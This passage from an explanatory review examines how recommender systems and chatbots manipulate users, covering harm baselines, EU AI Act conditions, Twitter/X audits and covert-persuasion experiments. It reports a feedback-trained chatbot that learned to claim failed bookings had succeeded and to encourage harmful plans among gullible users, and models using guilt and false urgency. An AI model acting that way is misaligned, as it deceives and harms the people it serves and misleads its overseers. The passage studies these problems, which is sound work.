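All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The +5 is the effect of the ranking on someone who uses the platform anyway, which is what an engineer would want to know. The +13 is the effect of the whole product, including whatever the user's friends post, and would matter more to someone deciding whether to delete their account. The company would presumably prefer the −3, because it could then truthfully advertise that its feed leaves people less hostile than its competitor's.

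The choice matters even more if the baseline becomes a training target. A system penalized for any distance from the user's initial state would be rewarded for holding hostility at 40, perhaps by hiding news of a real scandal that ought to have made the user angrier. If the target were the rival's 58, the system would be rewarded for making the user *more* hostile than they are now. The chronological feed falls between the two, with the user drifting from 40 to 50, but calling that drift natural doesn't make it good. Carroll and colleagues point out that their own approach and Farquhar and colleagues' method both still contain a value judgment, hidden in a design choice. Marking a state as delicate is another such choice. If the designer protects political beliefs but not moods, and hostility counts as a mood, nothing stops the system from raising it.

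We also never know the other numbers, because nobody can live through the same year both with and without the platform. A company could randomly assign users to a chronological feed and compare the groups, but this would give an average effect, and harm is defined for a particular person. An average of +5 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

Finally, even a perfect baseline only lets us measure change. To call the +5 harmful, someone has to decide that the extra hostility leaves the user worse off, and people will disagree about that for most political attitudes, often along party lines.

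### Doing without harm

One way to avoid judging harm is to count every intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues attribute this view to Kasirzadeh and Evans and to Krueger and colleagues. The first preprint's definition also didn't require harm, though it still required covertness. Dropping the harm requirement is attractive because nobody then has to choose a baseline or argue about which political attitudes are good for people.

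Carroll and colleagues object that this would count nearly every AI system that deals with people as manipulative, including useful ones. A system that uses reinforcement learning to decide the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't act on its incentive to change what students believe. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommender that they want to learn more maths.

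This objection to the definition seems decisive to many readers, but the broad view could still work as a screening rule. An auditor would first flag all intentional influence and then ask which of it people agreed to. The maths tutor would pass at the second step. The pupil has agreed to the aim, though not to any particular order of exercises, and that seems to be enough here.

Finding out what people agree to means asking about their meta-preferences, or what they want to want or do. Carroll and colleagues imagine Meta asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and using the answers in its recommender. The company could also ask afterwards whether users approve of how they have changed. The judgment then rests on what users have said, and doesn't require estimating what would have happened on a chronological feed.

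But the two answers may conflict. At 40, the user in the example might say that they don't want to become more hostile. At 55, they might say that they used to be naive and are glad they changed. If the later answer counts, a system that changes people thoroughly enough will always get their approval, but counting only the earlier one means disregarding anyone who is glad to have changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate whether such different selves can be compared. They also point out that some meta-preferences, such as wanting to spend less time on a platform, conflict directly with the platform's interests, and that it may be unethical to respect certain others.

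### Process harm and outcome harm

So far, harm has meant the state a person ends up in. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome harm, and distinguish it from process harm, the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning. Manipulation in their sense always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or behaviour in a way that goes against the person's interests.

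Susser and colleagues defend the same idea with the example of a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets someone to eat better, exercise and work hard. The person is healthier and perhaps richer, but no longer understands why they live as they do. Susser and colleagues compare this to a lifelong bad habit vanishing overnight, which would leave one pleased but also rather suspicious. They allow that the benefit can outweigh the harm, for instance when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life. A less dramatic example is making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations, mostly because people don't bother to opt out. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possibly beneficial manipulation that one could still call harmful, since it bypasses deliberation.

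Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that this assumes too quickly that manipulation reduces autonomy. They argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. For Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation involves process harm by definition, so that harm needs no further evidence. But somebody still has to show that a given message subverted anyone's reasoning, and a manipulative-looking message that the reader dismisses may not have done so.

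The distinction is still useful. In the hostility example, a recommender could do process harm while scoring −3 against its rival. Process is also easier to examine before release, because a developer can check what a model says without waiting to see how it affects users. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues use the count of manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm and persuasive efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

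### What the law asks for

In financial markets, regulators generally treat manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply and demand, and therefore of price. According to Carroll and colleagues, it must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom. This difference could decide a case involving a trading algorithm that learned a misleading pattern of orders by trial and error. An American prosecutor would have to find intention in either the firm or the software, while a British regulator could concentrate on how the orders affected the market.

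American consumer law takes a middle position on intent. Most state and federal rules on deceptive trade practices don't require it, but the legal scholar Lauren Willis, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, observes that courts treat proof of it as key evidence. Willis also sees two difficulties with covert and personalized influence. Courts usually ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, which makes little sense if the advertisement was meant for one individual at one moment of the day. The company may also have generated so many versions that it can't recover the one this person saw.

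The European Union's AI Act combines several tests. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes. Under Article 5(1)(a) as adopted, a system is prohibited if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective *or the effect* is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
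3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The first two conditions treat intent differently. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant it, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, help a little by stating that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. They also mention techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so a case like Janice's isn't excluded merely because she could see what was going on. The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions two days after they took effect, to encourage authorities to apply them uniformly, but the guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen reports in *Guidelines on Prohibited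 AI Practices*.

The third condition is a counterfactual, so it raises the baseline problem again. Article 5 doesn't specify whether "otherwise" means a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no product at all. The condition also concerns decisions and behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* criticized an earlier draft on this point, because a system could distort someone's preferences now and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later. The adopted text has the same limitation. The attitude of the user whose hostility rose to 55 has changed, but that user may not yet have made any decision that a court could examine.

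Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Five points of hostility in one person wouldn't qualify, though Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. Krook similarly worries that a therapy chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months or years of conversations, each of which seems insignificant. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook thinks it unlikely to prevent this kind, since there may be no single exchange that anyone would have thought to stop.

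## Testing recommender systems and language models

To test for manipulation, a researcher needs a system and people for it to influence, and either can be real or simulated. Carroll and colleagues use this to distinguish four types of study. A live audit examines how a deployed system affects its real users. A sock puppet audit tests a real system with automated accounts as the users. In a lab study, real people use a system that the researchers set up. In a simulation, software stands in for both the system and the users. The table shows how much difficulty Carroll and colleagues expect from some of the main problems.

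| Problem | Live audit | Sock puppet audit | Lab study with real users | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low | High | High | High |
| Access to the system | High | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Legal risk | Medium | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ethics | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Covering a long period | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Choosing a baseline | High | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |

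Researchers can audit a recommender system with a sock puppet account, for example by having it watch ten videos about dieting and recording what the site recommends next. The sock puppet has no beliefs or moods, so the audit shows what the system recommends but not how the recommendations affect people. Research on deployed systems also typically breaches the platform's user agreement, which exposes the researchers to lawsuits.

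Lab studies avoid that risk, but the researchers themselves have to expose people to manipulation. The ethical problem gets worse if they run the experiment outside the lab without telling the participants. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics AI agents used in a discontinued Reddit experiment, where University of Zurich researchers had the agents argue with people who didn't know they were part of a study.

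Simulations are cheap and can't hurt anyone, but researchers have to specify how the simulated users' preferences change, a process they don't understand well. A simulation can therefore show what a system would learn from users of a certain kind, but not how many such users exist.

### How recommenders might manipulate people

Carroll and colleagues suggest that clickbait and angry posts may already be simple cases of manipulation. A recommender can learn that people engage more with posts that make them angry or have sensational headlines, and then rank similar posts higher. This requires no planning beyond the next click. Companies have had to add explicit rules to demote such posts, which suggests that their systems had been promoting them. But the recommender may not be the only reason why such posts are common, since people also write more of whatever spreads well.

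In 2023, several platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering reinforcement learning aimed at long-term measures of engagement. One original reason for this approach was to reduce clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but may annoy the reader, so rewarding a system for visits over the next month discourages such headlines. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon also gives the system more chances to manipulate people, for example by getting them addicted over many weeks, and that such manipulation would probably be harder to detect.

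Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a recommender manipulates its users, because companies keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them. Twitter published some of its code in 2023 but withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers that an auditor would need most. The companies' own researchers have better access, but proof of manipulation would damage their employer's reputation, and executives may decline to fund work that threatens profits.

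### Audits of Twitter and X

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited Twitter users instead of asking the company for access. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. As a chronological baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

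The tweets the ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Its political tweets also made readers feel worse about the opposing political side (by 0.17). When Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the ranking's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's (by 0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking switched on.

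Of the four axes, this audit mainly tests harm, using what people say they want as the standard. It doesn't measure intent or covertness. It doesn't test for an incentive either, but the incentive is fairly clear, since the system is known to have ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. The results fit the idea that the ranking exploits impulses people don't endorse, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people enjoy political fights and don't like to admit it in a survey.

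Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This is a problem for the proposal to base recommendations on what users say they want, though a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets and might find civil ones from the other side.

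The audit recorded reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, so it can't show whether the ranking has a lasting effect on anyone's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when Twitter became X, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The sample was 4,965 people, according to PsyPost (2026). Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, says they ran the study independently of the platform and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed.

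People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards more conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed how much people disliked the other party's supporters (affective polarization).

This experiment measures influence against a baseline but mostly doesn't address the four axes. A shift towards conservative views is not itself a harm, and the experiment doesn't test whether the system shifted people's views because that raised engagement. The asymmetry also complicates the use of a chronological feed as the baseline. If switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effects, people on the chronological feed may still be under its influence. For example, Milli and colleagues describe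 how a ranking could affect which accounts people follow, which in turn determines what fills the chronological feed.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, another audit done without internal access, proposes a mechanism that would connect the incentive to the harm. On average, the feed amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats may reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then counts the replies as engagement and shows more posts of the same kind. If so, the system benefits from a reaction that users would rather not have. The audit's data are consistent with this loop, but nobody has yet tested it causally.

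*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternatives to platforms' default rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarization, in a field experiment with 9,386 users. Polarization fell without a loss of engagement, so a platform that changes its ranking may lose less revenue than expected.

### Training a chatbot on user feedback

For language models, the evidence in 2023 was preliminary. Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to them, and their account of how manipulation might arise was largely conjecture. They suggested that a model might manipulate people because of imitation or RLHF, or because manipulation helps it achieve some other goal. In the board game Diplomacy, for instance, players have to negotiate alliances to capture territory.

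*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the part of this account about feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on these ratings using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

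The conversations covered four situations: a user with a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs; a user asking whether to try something harmful; a user with political questions; and a user who wants to book a ticket. In the last situation, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

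At first, all the simulated users rewarded this sort of behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with a personal problem. Williams and colleagues repeated those conversations with a mixture of users. Most disliked harmful encouragement, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of it. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible.

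Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. The first added standard safety training data. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but it improved the chatbot's scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer. The second used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

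The study writes the incentive into its simulated users and measures whether training leads the model to act on it. It does, even though nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone. This is the clearest demonstration so far that the unintended manipulation Carroll and colleagues had in mind can arise in a language model. Harm and covertness are mostly built into the situations. Encouraging someone to take drugs is harmful on almost any view, and the booking error was invisible by design. Because the users were simulated, no real person was unaware of the manipulation or worse off because of it.

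The experiments also provide evidence on intent. The model gave harmful replies to users who would reward them and withheld them from users who wouldn't, so its behaviour depended on its effect on people. That is close to what Kenton and colleagues look for in their test for agents. Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users but nearly always justified this as being for their own good, sometimes by misreading their situation. This could be evidence of intent, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model chose its reply, and here training seems to have distorted it towards excuses for whatever had earned a thumbs up.

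One objection is that the researchers invented the vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes this matter less, since we only have to believe that a few people sometimes reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, although real people may give a chatbot weaker clues about who they are. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. The worry about long horizons remains open. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

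### Giving a chatbot a covert goal

Simulated users can't show whether manipulation works on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. They could then act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus to a charity. Participants learned afterwards that the petition and the charity were fictitious.

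The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. Some talked to a model with a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. They checked only the public policy conversations because that was where they had validated the method. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Conversations lasted at least five turns. Even at the lower rate, if each reply had an independent chance of containing a cue, about 37% of five-reply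 conversations would contain at least one.

In public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly, even though one gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other. This suggests that most of the influence came from something other than manipulation, perhaps ordinary argument. With investments, however, where the model was most effective overall, explicit instructions to manipulate made it better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. With supplements, the model that had only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening such views.

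Results also differed by cue. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged an out-group. These are only correlations. The model might, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

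Of the four axes, the experiments measure only harm, in both process and outcome, though for ethical reasons no participant could come to real harm. The researchers hid the model's goal in every condition, so covertness didn't vary. They also gave the model its goal, so the study doesn't show that a model would start manipulating people unprompted. In the condition without instructions to manipulate, the tactics came from the model, which fits the idea that models learn them from human writing. The 8.8% doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, because the study had no condition in which the model chatted without a goal.

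### Eight weeks of covert argument

A single conversation about an assigned topic is also unlike how most people use chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

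Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their conclusion is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot how to vote than about those who rarely discuss politics with one.

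As with Gemini, the researchers supplied the goal, so the trial takes intent as given and doesn't test for an incentive. It measures a change in attitude but not whether the change is harmful. It also doesn't isolate the effect of covertness, because the two treatments differed in how much persuasion people received. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it.

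*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which some participants learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them. This disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues in the experiment, while a simple label had little effect. The two results are compatible. Hiding the aim seems to make a given argument more effective, but a chatbot that has to hide its aim may get few chances to argue.

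The effect of an open conversation may not last, either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that people's attitudes had moved 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with AI, but only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. If the 21 points in the eight-week trial shrank by the same proportion, about 3 would remain, still more than the covert chatbot achieved.
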